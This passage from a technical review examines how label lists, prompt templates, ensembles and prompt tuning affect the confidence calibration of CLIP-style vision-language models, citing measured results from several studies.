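| 100 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Keeping a confidence of 0.98 with 1,000 labels would require a gap of 0.107, and each tenfold increase in the number of labels adds about 0.023 to the required gap.

Real labels vary in how closely they match an image, and a few close ones often affect confidence more than the many distant ones. Ren and colleagues found a median margin of only 0.005 between the correct label and the closest incorrect one. At scale 100, this margin gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, so confidence in the correct label can't exceed 0.62, even if the user deletes all the distant labels.

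Levine and colleagues could use one fitted temperature for lists of 10 to 1,000 labels, even though the formula depends strongly on K, partly because accuracy usually falls along with confidence when a task has more classes. Calibration compares the two, so if both fall by 20 points, the gap between them stays the same. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) also varied the label sets and reported good calibration after temperature scaling across a range of test distributions.

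The other reason is that ECE is an average. For example, CLIP might label ten pictures with a confidence of 0.7. Seven are clear pictures of dogs, which it labels correctly, and its confidence is low only because "puppy" is also on the list. It labels the other three incorrectly. Accuracy in this bin is 70%, so its calibration error is zero, even though 0.7 is too low for seven of the pictures and too high for three.

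The effect of the label list is easier to see when the images stay the same. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, kept them the same in a test of conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. The method uses labelled images to choose a threshold at which the set contains the correct label for, say, 90% of images. They set the threshold with part of ImageNet's label list, then extended the list to all 1,000 labels without adding images of the new classes.

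When a list of 250 labels was extended to 1,000, the share of prediction sets containing the correct label fell from 90% to between 78% and 80% for CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation) and SigLIP with a softmax. When the list started at 750 labels, the share fell by less than two points. Some loss is expected because every new label lowers the probability of the correct one, pushing it below the threshold for some images. Under a different rule, which adds up probabilities from the most probable label downwards, the share fell by at most 3.7 points, because labels ranked below the correct one have little effect on the total above it. Choosing a new threshold with the full list restored 90% under either rule, but this requires labelled images again.

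### What longer lists do to accuracy

Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100's 20 groups of five related classes. One group consists of bees, beetles, butterflies, caterpillars and cockroaches. CLIP-B/32 classified 81.2% of the pictures of these insects correctly when the list contained only these five labels, but 57.0% of the same pictures when the other 95 labels were added.

Averaged over the stages of the expansion, the loss was 21 points for medium-sized mammals such as foxes and raccoons, but only half a point for flowers. The number of labels is therefore a poor predictor of the loss, which depends on whether any new label resembles the old ones.

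Merging whole datasets produced the same pattern. When Ren and colleagues combined the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the average accuracy of CLIP-B/16 fell from 74.7% to 43.3%. When they combined lists of flowers, pet breeds and car models, it stayed at 72.3%. But the drop to 43.3% overstates how much worse CLIP became at recognizing things. CIFAR-10 has the class "cat" and ImageNet has "tiger cat", so labeling a CIFAR-10 picture "tiger cat" counts as an error even if the picture shows a tiger cat.

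Ren and colleagues also searched WordNet, a large database of English words, for the three nouns that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when added as labels. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. They suspect that CLIP represents abstract words poorly. Another explanation is that some of these words fit the images. Equidae is the biological family that includes horses, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and "bitmap" describes a thumbnail 32 pixels wide fairly well. The result is a worst case, since a user is unlikely to add such words by accident, but it matters for any service that lets strangers add labels.

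For an unmodified CLIP, one test with every label that might ever be used gives a lower bound on accuracy for the same images with any shorter list that includes the correct labels. This is because a correct label with the highest cosine on the longest list also has the highest cosine on every shorter list that includes it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) build on a bound of this kind in *Vocabulary Scaling Law*. Many methods for fine-tuning CLIP do badly when the list grows, because their designers assumed a fixed list, and *Vocabulary Scaling Law* recommends tuning with the entire vocabulary instead. The bound doesn't apply to confidence, which changes with the list even when the winning label stays the same.

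### When the correct label is missing

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when the correct label is missing from the list. They classified each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed. Every answer in the second run is wrong, so a useful confidence score should be lower there than for the correct answers in the first run.

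The experiment covered six models: CLIP-B/32, ALIGN, CoCa, ImageBind, SigLIP and LanguageBind. For each, the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first run. With the best score for each model, precision, the share of all accepted answers that were correct, ranged from 46% for CLIP to 58% for LanguageBind. About half of the accepted answers were therefore labels for images whose correct label was missing. Stricter thresholds helped little, because even the best model had to discard almost 89% of its correct answers to reach 95% precision.

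Precision depends on how many images have no correct label, and the test had more of these than correct answers. CLIP answered 31,023 images correctly in the first run, so accepting every answer from both runs would have given a precision of 38%. The counts imply that the threshold accepted about 69% of the wrong answers from the second run. If one image in 20 had no correct label, the same threshold would give a precision of about 94%, ignoring ordinary misclassifications. The 69% is more useful to someone whose collection has a different mix of images with and without a correct label.

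Miller and colleagues compared three scores: the highest cosine, the highest softmax probability, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the labels. In the dog example, the cosine works best, because removing "dog" lowers the highest cosine from 0.28 to 0.25 but leaves the confidence at 0.95. On ImageNet, the cosine worked worst. CLIP's AUROC was 72.2% with the cosine, 79.7% with the softmax probability and 80.2% with the entropy. The softmax probability also did better than the cosine for the other four models for which they reported both.

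The likely reason is that cosines vary between pictures for reasons unrelated to the labels, so a correct match in one photograph may have a lower cosine than a wrong match in another. The softmax removes any shift in the cosines that all the labels share. Removing one of ImageNet's many dog breeds from the labels also tends to leave several others with similar cosines, so confidence usually falls, unlike in the example.

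Miller and colleagues also added random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", to the label list, so that images whose correct label was missing had something else to match. They rejected an image if one of these strings matched it best. The strings are a simple form of negative label, and later methods choose the extra words instead of drawing them at random. The table gives the results with 2,500 strings. Its third column gives the share of images that still received one of the 999 wrong labels after the correct one was removed. Without the strings, this share is 100%.

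| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Unlisted images that still got a label | Precision at 95% recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1%, 57.3% | 70% | 46.2%, 49.8% |
| ALIGN | 65.2%, 61.2% | 75% | 48.1%, 49.5% |
| CoCa | 63.4%, 58.2% | 69% | 46.0%, 50.9% |
| SigLIP | 75.7%, 69.0% | 52% | 52.1%, 60.2% |
| ImageBind | 76.8%, 68.4% | 46% | 52.8%, 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5%, 69.1% | 42% | 54.7%, 68.2% |

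The strings lowered accuracy by 4 to 9.4 points, because some images whose correct label was on the list matched a string better. For ImageBind, they caught 54% of the unlisted images and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. At those rates, if a user sets no threshold and counts a lost correct answer and an accepted unlisted image as equally bad, the strings help only when more than about 13% of images are unlisted. CLIP rejected 30% of images, but the strings helped it less than that figure might suggest. Miller and colleagues found that, with 500 strings, most of the images CLIP rejected already had low confidence, so a threshold would have caught them without the strings.

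Replacing the random words with random vectors gave less predictable results. With 2,500 random vectors, LanguageBind's accuracy hardly changed, but it rejected only 2% of the unlisted images. SigLIP rejected 95% of them, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%.

### Making the list fit the task

Expanding the list until every image has a correct label would probably not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues tested a step in this direction by adding WordNet nouns related to ImageNet's classes, though not their closest relatives. As the list grew, models became less accurate on the original classes and worse at recognizing images whose label was missing. A very long list also contains many words for the same thing, so confidence is low even for easy pictures.

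Merging synonyms after the softmax partly fixes the problem, but adding their probabilities introduces a bias. "Dog" and "puppy" add up to 0.97, more than the 0.95 that "dog" had alone, because two entries on the list give dogs twice the weight they had before. Averaging the exponentials of the synonyms, or keeping only the largest, restores 0.95 here. Someone still has to decide which labels are synonyms. "Puppy" is interchangeable with "dog" for a photo album but not for an animal shelter that records ages, and merging "tiger cat" into "cat" removes a distinction that another user may need.

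The correction for class frequencies, which adds log πₖ to each logit, also helps with long lists because it gives rare labels little weight. Suppose ten of 1,000 labels account for 99% of the images in equal shares, and the best label is one of those ten and leads every other label by 0.06. The correction then raises its confidence from 0.29 to 0.98, the same as if the list had only those ten labels. The correction can also deal with synonyms if the user divides the frequency of dogs between "dog" and "puppy" before adding their probabilities. But the user has to know the frequencies, and the correction doesn't help with an image that fits none of the labels.

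When the class frequencies are unknown, one can try to match them over a whole batch of images. Sharma and Dutta tested Conf-OT, a method that adjusts the scores of unlabelled images so that the classes appear in the same proportions as in the calibration data. On drawings of the ImageNet classes, it raised the overall share of CLIP's prediction sets that contained the correct label from 86% to 90%, the intended level. For the worst class, however, none of the sets contained the correct label before or after the adjustment.

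### Scores that don't depend on the other labels

SigLIP's sigmoid scores each label separately, so adding "puppy" leaves the score of "dog" unchanged, although the winning label can still change. The winning score also doesn't show how close the second label came. If an image of a beagle matches "foxhound" almost as well as "beagle", both labels can get high scores. This may explain why, in Miller and colleagues' results, SigLIP's sigmoid score separated correct answers from those given when the correct label wasn't offered with an AUROC of 81.0%, but from ordinary misclassifications with only 70.2%. CLIP's softmax score reached 79.7% and 80.7% in the same two comparisons.

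Sigmoid scores also don't add up to 1, so methods that treat them as shares of a total fail. When Sharma and Dutta used SigLIP's sigmoid scores on ImageNet with the rule that adds up probabilities, the average set contained 568 of the 1,000 labels. When the scores were first put through a softmax, the average set contained about five.

Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, combine the two approaches. They score each label against a fixed bank of reference names instead of the user's other labels. For a softmax, the score of label c becomes

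exp(s·c) / ( exp(s·c) + Σ exp(s·b) ),

where c also stands for the label's cosine and the sum runs over the cosines b of the bank names. If the bank has 500 names, each with a cosine of 0.20, "dog" gets 0.86, "cat" 0.23 and "horse" 0.01. Adding "puppy" gives it 0.86 too and changes none of the others. The scores no longer add up to 1, but each one still depends on how far the label stands out from a large set of alternatives.

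Munim and colleagues found that a threshold set with one list of labels can fail with a longer list in segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. Using 150 label names, they set a threshold on each model's scores so that the set of labels above it would omit the correct one for 10% of pixels. With 845 names, the same thresholds omitted the correct label for between 13.8% and 15.4% of pixels in CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP models. The size of the sets gave little sign of these extra errors. In one CAT-Seg model, the sets grew from an average of 1.91 labels per pixel to 2.16, but meeting the 10% target would have required 3.47.

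In another model, SED, the sets became larger than necessary. The simple algebra of the softmax doesn't apply to SED and CAT-Seg because they process all the labels together. Adding a label can raise or lower the score of an existing one, and can even change the odds between two existing labels.

With the reference bank, every model met the target at every list length. For CAT-Seg and SED, using the bank added at most one label per pixel compared with choosing a new threshold for the longer list. But the guarantee covers only the original names. In one CAT-Seg model with the bank, the threshold excluded the correct label for 34% of the pixels belonging to added names. Munim and colleagues didn't test the method on classifying whole images, though the formula applies there too.

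A fixed bank is most useful when the list of candidate labels differs from image to image. In 2023 Alessandro Conti and colleagues proposed vocabulary-free image classification, in which software chooses the candidate labels for each image. A softmax over these labels makes confidence hard to compare between images. If the software proposes "dog", "sofa" and "window" for one image of a dog, "dog" may get more than 0.99. If it proposes "dog", "puppy" and "hound" for another, equally clear image of a dog, "dog" may get 0.33.

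Munim and colleagues tested segmentation under similar conditions by adding the names a language model listed for each image to the original 150. In the three models they tested this way, the old thresholds omitted the correct label for 20.5% to 21.5% of pixels. Thresholds chosen with all 845 names omitted it for 12.6% to 30.3%, and thresholds on the bank-based scores omitted it for 9.9%.

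## Prompt wording and prompt ensembles

The sentence around each label also affects confidence. CLIP's text encoder embeds the whole sentence, so "a photo of a dog" and "a blurry photo of a dog" have different embeddings and slightly different cosine similarities with the same picture.

### Even and uneven shifts

If a change of template moves the embedding of label k by a vector dₖ, the label's cosine with an image x changes by x·dₖ. Moving every label by the same vector would leave the probabilities unchanged, because a change common to all the cosines cancels in the softmax. But if a template lowers the cosine of "dog" by 0.03 and the other two by 0.02, the lead of "dog" over "cat" shrinks from 3 logits to 2, and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88. A larger uneven shift can change which label is most probable.

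Real templates shift labels unevenly, since an even shift would never change accuracy. In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) compared bare class names with "A photo of {}." for CLIP-B/16 and for LiT, a Google model that pairs an already trained image encoder with a newly trained text encoder. On ImageNet, the template raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 66.4% and left LiT's almost unchanged. It lowered LiT's accuracy from 90.4% to 82.1% on 196 car models but raised it from 25.8% to 39.0% on satellite images.

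It can be useful for a change in prompt wording to affect some classes more than others. In a list of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" should move the text embedding for "boxer" a long way and the one for "beagle" hardly at all.

A template whose fixed words dominate the sentence can also pull all the label embeddings together, which shrinks the gaps between their cosine similarities to the image. Confidence then falls as it would with a higher temperature, even if the ranking of the labels stays the same.

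In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) measured how this spread relates to calibration. They tried 80 templates one at a time with CLIP-B/16 on car models and found clearly different ECEs at similar accuracy. They then measured spread as the average distance of the label embeddings from their mean. Among templates with accuracy within 3% of the best for each dataset, a wider spread went with a lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for a ResNet-50 and −0.76 for B/16. *A-TPT* (2025) also tried 80 templates, looking at the angles between label embeddings, and reports that calibration can vary a lot between templates with comparable accuracy.

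A wider spread tends to raise confidence, so the correlation suggests that these models were underconfident with the narrow templates. That would fit Singha and colleagues' finding that a fitted temperature below 1 improved an untuned B/16. Correlations across templates can't show whether this explanation is correct. If it is, fitting a temperature would achieve much the same as choosing a better template, and a template with a wide spread would worsen the calibration of an overconfident model.

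### How the standard ensemble works

Instead of choosing one template, a user can combine many. OpenAI wrote 80 for ImageNet, including "a cropped photo of a {}." and "a drawing of a {}." The standard ensemble turns them into one embedding per label:

1. Put the label into each of the 80 templates and encode the 80 sentences.
2. Rescale each embedding to length 1.
3. Average the 80 embeddings, entry by entry.
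4. Rescale the average to length 1 and use it as the label's embedding.

The software does this once for each label, before it processes any images, so classifying an image takes no longer than with a single template. In Allingham and colleagues' tests, the 80 templates raised CLIP-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3%.

### Why the last step raises the effective scale

The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. Take M embeddings u₁ to u_M of one label, with an average cosine of ρ between different templates. The squared length of their mean is

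(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ.

Of the M² products in this sum, M compare an embedding with itself and equal 1. The other M(M − 1) average ρ. The length is therefore

√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ).

For M = 80 and an illustrative ρ of 0.85, this length is about 0.92. An image's cosine with the final embedding is the average of its 80 separate cosines divided by this length, so step 4 makes it about 8% larger than that average. If every label has the same ρ, this has the same effect as raising the logit scale from 100 to 108.

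In the dog example, suppose the three cosines average 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 over the templates, and rescaling raises them to 0.303, 0.271 and 0.238. The lead of "dog" over "cat" grows from 3 logits to 3.25, and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.95 to 0.96. Most of the stretch comes from the first few templates. Five templates with the same ρ stretch the cosines by 7%, and no number of templates can stretch them by more than 8.5%, because the length never falls below √ρ.

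A fitted temperature can correct for a change that stretches all the gaps between logits by the same factor. Levine and colleagues found that the best temperature T barely changed with the prompt, but if a single template needs T = 1.55, stretching the gaps by 8% would raise the best T to about 1.68.

A stretch that differs between labels is harder to correct. If the template embeddings for "cat" are less similar to each other, with a ρ of 0.80, their average is shorter and step 4 stretches its cosine by 12%, from 0.25 to 0.279. The lead of "dog" then shrinks to 2.4 logits, and its probability falls to 0.92 instead of rising. The difference in ρ has a large effect because the division stretches each label's whole cosine, which is much larger than the gap between labels.

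Averaging can lower confidence in another way. When the list of labels is long, a single template often gives some label a high cosine by chance, and averaging over many templates removes part of that advantage. The algebra therefore gives the size of the stretch but not the net change in confidence.

### Averaging probabilities instead

A user could also run a separate softmax for each template and average the probabilities. The two methods differ most when templates disagree. Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "cat", and "dog" leads by 5 logits with one template but trails by 1 with another. The probabilities of "dog" are 0.99 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the embeddings averages the logits instead, which gives "dog" a lead of 2 and a probability of 0.88, even before the final rescaling.

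The confidence from averaged probabilities can never exceed the average of the templates' separate confidences, which is 0.86 here. Disagreement between templates lowers confidence less when embeddings are averaged, because the resulting confidence can exceed that average. However, averaging probabilities requires storing 80 embeddings per label, and OpenAI averaged embeddings so that it could store just one.

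Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks is known to improve calibration. Averaging over prompt templates is a weaker kind of ensemble because all the templates use the same image embedding. If the image encoder mistakes a fox for a dog, rewording the labels may not reveal the mistake. There seem to be no published ECE measurements comparing the two kinds of averaging for CLIP templates.

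Some papers use a third version, which averages the logits and omits step 4. Yoon and colleagues did this with four templates, such as "a photo of a" and "a picture of the". Because this version avoids the stretch, its confidences aren't directly comparable with those from the standard ensemble.

### More templates, worse calibration

Tu and colleagues compared sets of 1, 5, 30 and 80 templates on five OpenAI models, from a ResNet-50 to the largest L/14. Fewer templates generally lowered accuracy, but the single template "a photo of a {label}" gave a lower calibration error than the full set of 80.

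The stretch could explain this if the models were already overconfident on the test images. If they were underconfident, the ensemble could instead have raised accuracy more than confidence. Fitting a separate temperature for each set of templates would show how much of the difference comes from the scale alone. Either way, a user who switches from one template to 80 to improve accuracy should measure calibration again.

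### Wording and the detection of unfamiliar images

Ensembles can also help flag images that fit none of the labels. Ming and colleagues used five templates: "A photo of a", "A blurry photo of a", "A photo of many", "A photo of the large" and "A photo of the small", each followed by the label. With CLIP-L and ImageNet's labels, their detector's average FPR95 fell from 38.17% with one template to 35.23% with five. Ensembles also raised ImageNet accuracy, by 2% for CLIP-B and 3% for CLIP-L.

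The five templates did slightly better at detection than OpenAI's 80. Tu and colleagues, using the same five, also found them better than the 80 when the OOD images came from SUN, a collection of scenes. This is possibly because the 80 include templates for drawings and other unusual renditions. Such templates help CLIP recognize unusual pictures of a listed class, but may also bring the label closer to pictures of other things. Neither group tested this explanation. The 8% stretch is an unlikely cause, since Ming and colleagues' detector performed about equally well with τ at 1 and at 10, a far larger change.

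Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, compared the effects of changing the prompt wording and degrading the images. Their detector used CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet's labels and an equal number of extra prompts for unfamiliar content, such as "an unrelated object". Before any changes, it averaged 92.62% AUROC and 32.87% FPR95 across four OOD datasets.

In one study, researchers first added noise and blur to the images. AUROC stayed nearly level for most types of damage, even when severe, but fell more with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They published these results as curves without exact figures. They then reworded the prompts for the known classes, using synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures. The further the new embeddings were from the originals, the more AUROC tended to fall, with a correlation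 of about −0.42.

Lee and colleagues conclude that detection is robust to image noise but highly sensitive to wording. Their evidence shows some sensitivity to wording, but it is weaker than this conclusion implies. The correlation of −0.42 between embedding distance and the change in AUROC means that distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation. A severe blur and a paraphrase also have no common unit of comparison, and replacing a class name with a synonym can change which pictures the label covers.

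The design may also have increased the effect, because Lee and colleagues reworded only the prompts for known classes and kept the extra prompts fixed. A shift common to all the known classes therefore does not cancel, since it moves them relative to extra prompts such as "an unrelated object". A detector that uses only the known labels would not be affected by this shift.

They also warn about typing errors and deliberate manipulation of prompts, but tested neither. The experiments they cite varied the length and vocabulary of the extra prompts. Both affected performance, and the best length differed between OOD datasets.

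### Giving some templates more weight

A template such as "a satellite photo of {}." is useful for aerial images and useless for pets. Allingham and colleagues devised a way to weight templates for a task without labelled images. They collected 247 templates that other researchers had written for many datasets, and scored each one as follows:

1. Compute the logits of all the task's labels for a set of unlabelled images from the task.
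2. For each label, subtract its average logit over general images. This average gives equal weight to 20,000 images from the web and to the task's own images.
3. Take the highest remaining value for each image, and average these values over the images. The result is the template's score.
4. Apply a softmax to the scores of all the templates, which gives weights that add up to 1.

Without step 2, templates containing the word "person" scored highly on ImageNet and on SUN397, whose classes are places. Allingham and colleagues suggest that such words are common in web captions, and that people often appear in pictures of places. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP-B/16.

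| Text used for each label | ImageNet | Average of 11 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 63.9% | 65.7% |
| "A photo of {}." | 66.4% | 68.1% |
| Templates written for the dataset, equal weights | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| All 247 templates, equal weights | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| All 247 templates, weighted | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| Best-scoring templates only | 68.6% | 71.2% |

Automatic weighting matched templates that people had tuned by hand on labelled images. It did worse on some specialized tasks, such as flowers, where it reached 67.6% against 71.2% for the handwritten set. The result in the last row depends partly on labels, because Allingham and colleagues chose the cut-off for selecting templates by comparing accuracies.

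They report no calibration results, and their formula needs correcting before anyone uses it to estimate confidence. It divides the weighted sum of logits by the number of templates, although the weights already add up to 1. This doesn't change which label scores highest, but applying the formula as written reduces a logit scale of 100 to about 0.4 and makes all the labels almost equally probable.

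Averaging the embeddings with these weights and then rescaling to length 1 avoids that problem but brings back the stretch. For weights wᵢ, and with ρ the same for every pair of templates, the length before rescaling is

√( ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢ² ).

On ImageNet the largest weight was 0.0585, which keeps the sum of squares below 0.02. With ρ at 0.85, the stretch is again about 8%. The weighting may also affect confidence in another way, because it gives more weight to templates for which the best label scores well above its usual level, and those templates probably also give higher confidence.

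### Text written by language models

Allingham and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for 179 more templates, with new adjectives ("panoramic"), media ("engraving") and categories ("a type of insect"). Adding them to the pool lowered the weighted ensemble's average accuracy over all 16 datasets from 67.4% to 67.3%, so the weighting evidently didn't filter out all the unhelpful templates.

A language model can also write a different description for each class, for example by mentioning an okapi's striped legs. This should help separate classes that look alike, but it also shifts the classes' similarity scores unevenly because their descriptions differ. One label may get a phrase that matches many pictures, while another gets a rare technical term. If the first label's cosine similarity rises by 0.01 more than the second's, its odds relative to the second rise by a factor of 2.7, whether or not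 the picture shows the described feature.

In their extended study, Tu and colleagues found that prompts written by language models improve accuracy but may not improve calibration or OOD detection, and that no way of writing them was consistently best. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) improves calibration using attributes that a language model lists for each class, but it also tunes the prompt at test time, so its results don't isolate the effect of the attributes. None of these comparisons reports calibration for SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, and it is unclear whether wording affects their confidence as much as it affects CLIP's.

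## Confidence after prompt learning and test-time tuning

A user can train a prompt template instead of choosing one by hand. This usually raises accuracy on the task, but it also changes the label embeddings and therefore the model's confidence.

### Training the words of a prompt

The text encoder receives a template such as "a photo of a" as a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. CoOp (Context Optimization), the method of *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), replaces them with trainable vectors v₁ to v_M and leaves the class name as it is. The sequence for "dog" becomes v₁, v₂, …, v_M, "dog". Training then works as follows:

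1. Collect a few labelled images per class, often 16.
2. Compute the softmax over the task's labels with the current vectors.
3. Adjust the vectors to lower the cross-entropy, the average −log p of the correct label.
4. Repeat, while both encoders and the logit scale stay fixed.

With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp trains only 8,192 parameters. Since the logit scale stays at 100, training can change confidence only by moving the label embeddings.

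Prompt learning with cross-entropy can produce poor calibration, even though people use the same loss to fit a temperature. With 16 images per class, the training set is easy to fit. Once the model classifies every image correctly, the loss still falls as the correct label's score rises further above the others, so confidence can keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, saw a similar pattern when they tracked MaPLe, which trains vectors in both encoders, as it was trained to classify car models. Accuracy on the trained classes levelled off while the outputs kept drifting from the original CLIP's. The calibration error first fell and then rose. Accuracy on classes absent from training eventually declined as well.

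A user can put any new class name after the trained vectors, but they may not work well with it. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CoOp overfits the classes it trains on. The paper's method, CoCoOp, adds a small network that computes part of the prompt from each image, and does better than CoOp on new classes.

### Trained classes and new classes

In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned CLIP-B/16 with seven methods. They split the classes of each of 11 datasets into two groups, trained on one, and measured ECE on both. The last column of the table gives the ECE on the new classes after they fitted a temperature on the trained ones.

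| Method | Trained classes | New classes | New classes, with T from trained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 3.58% | 4.43% | 5.20% |
| CoOp | 2.95% | 13.84% | 12.95% |
| CoCoOp | 3.71% | 6.29% | 9.18% |
| MaPLe | 2.76% | 5.77% | 6.68% |
| ProDA | 5.11% | 4.27% | 7.70% |
| KgCoOp | 5.83% | 4.36% | 8.49% |
| ProGrad | 5.76% | 4.22% | 10.25% |
| PromptSRC | 3.76% | 3.84% | 6.77% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tuned models tend to be underconfident on trained classes and overconfident on new ones, the reverse of what they had expected. On average, different methods seem to make most of the two kinds of error. CoOp is better calibrated than untuned CLIP on the trained classes but far worse on new ones. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC use the original CLIP as a teacher, which keeps their confidence low on the trained classes even as their accuracy there rises. On new classes they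 are about as well calibrated as untuned CLIP, or slightly better.

The last column shows why ordinary temperature scaling fails here. If a model is underconfident on the trained classes, the fitted T is below 1 and raises confidence on all classes, including new ones where no increase was needed. For ProDA on ImageNet, the fitted T cut the error on trained classes from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised it on new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%. Averaged over the datasets, the error on new classes rose for every tuning method except CoOp.

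Fitting the temperature on labels from the new classes doesn't solve the problem either, because no single temperature suits both new and trained classes. When Wang and colleagues did this for CoOp, calibration error fell to 7.56% on the new classes but rose from 2.95% to 13.05% on the trained ones.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that tuning makes the gap between the scores of the best label and the runner-up too narrow on trained classes, which causes underconfidence, and too wide on new ones, which causes overconfidence. Its method adds two terms to the training loss, one that widens narrow gaps and another that keeps the statistics of the embeddings close to those of the original CLIP.

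*M-PFT* (2026) attributes the underconfidence to label embeddings collapsing towards each other, and enforces an angular margin between classes to prevent this. Applied to CoOp with CLIP-B/32, the method gave an ECE of 2.98% on trained classes and 4.70% on new ones. The same paper reports an ECE of 9.03% for ProDA on new classes, more than twice the figure in the table, on a slightly different set of datasets. Results for a method therefore don't carry over reliably from one study to another.

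### Correcting new classes without labels

Wang and colleagues also looked for a correction that needs no images of the new classes. They noticed that a tuned model is more confident, and worse calibrated, on labels whose text embeddings lie far from those of the trained classes. Their distance-aware calibration (DAC) measures how far tuning has pushed each label away:

P(c) = exp(−d(c)), and γ(c) = P_tuned(c) / P_original(c),

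where d(c) is the average distance from the embedding of label c to its five nearest trained labels. The software multiplies all the logits for an image by γ of the predicted label, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/γ. Trained labels keep γ = 1. Since γ equals exp(d_original − d_tuned), only the change in distance matters.

Suppose "dog" is a new label, and tuning increased its average distance from 0.5 to 0.8. Then γ is 0.74, the lead of "dog" over "cat" shrinks from 3 logits to 2.2, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.89.

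DAC lowered CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84% to 7.00%. It helped most with confident predictions. On DTD, a dataset of textures, CoOp's predictions with confidence around 0.9 were overconfident by 42 points, and DAC reduced this gap to 11. DAC made less difference for methods that started with lower ECE, reducing CoCoOp's from 6.29% to 4.82% and KgCoOp's only from 4.36% to 4.32%. Even with DAC, CoOp was still worse calibrated on new classes than untuned CLIP.

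The softmax uses only the similarity between the image and each label, not the distance to the trained labels. DAC therefore relies on a correlation that may not hold for every tuned model. Lv and colleagues found that DAC raised the error on new classes for four of the five methods they tried. For example, ProGrad's error rose from 5.04% to 6.13%, while MaPLe's fell from 7.80% to 5.91%. They left out CoOp, for which DAC had worked best.

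Their alternative, shift-aware calibration (SAC), computes a correction for each image. It compares the N cosines of the tuned model, c′ₖ, with those of the original, cₖ:

z = (1/N) Σₖ |c′ₖ − cₖ|, and γ = 1.10 · exp(−15z).

γ again multiplies the logits. If tuning changed the cosines by 0.02 on average, γ is 0.81 and the confidence in "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.91. If tuning left the cosines unchanged, γ is 1.10 and the confidence rises to 0.96, an increase meant to correct underconfidence. At an average change of about 0.006, γ is 1 and the confidence stays the same.

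On new classes, SAC lowered the average ECE of the five methods from 5.31% to 4.19% when it included an optional step that squares γ if it is below 0.9 or above 1. Without that step, the average was 4.88%, and SAC made PromptSRC's calibration slightly worse. On trained classes, an ordinary temperature fitted with labels had a lower average ECE than SAC, at 3.0% against 3.3%.

The formula also reacts to changes that don't affect confidence. If tuning lowers every cosine by 0.03, for example, z is 0.03 and SAC multiplies the logits by 0.70. Subtracting the average change from each difference first would avoid this, although Lv and colleagues don't test it.

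### Tuning other parts of the model

Overconfidence on new classes also occurs without prompt learning. When Wang and colleagues trained both encoders with FLYP, the average ECE on new classes was 13.27%, close to CoOp's. DAC reduced it to 10.40%.

The choice of trainable parameters also affects calibration in federated learning. Singha and colleagues found that CoOp's ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.93% with pooled data to 9.27% with federated training, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.4%. Some of that increase in ECE may come from averaging over clients with few test images, as with their temperature curves. Comparing the tuning methods is more informative because they all used the same clients.

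On CIFAR-10, federated CoOp had an ECE of 4.94%, and with an added calibration loss it was 4.98%. AdaptFormer, which trains small modules inside the encoder instead of the prompt, reached 3.00% without a calibration loss. Its accuracy was also higher (96.8% against 92.4%). Singha and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how far the clients' updates and logits drift apart, which depends more on which parameters are tuned than on how the updates are combined.

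An adversarial image contains tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, observed that such changes often lower CLIP's uncertainty along with its accuracy, so CLIP can be more confident on an attacked image than on the clean one. Some adversarial tuning methods defend against these attacks by training the image encoder to give both versions the same softmax probabilities. But the softmax discards the overall level of the cosines, so that level can still drift during training.

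Lu and colleagues preserve the overall level of the cosines by converting each cosine c into an amount of evidence, exp((c + 1)/0.07). These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. The distribution narrows as the total evidence grows, and lowering all the cosines by 0.10 divides that total by about four.

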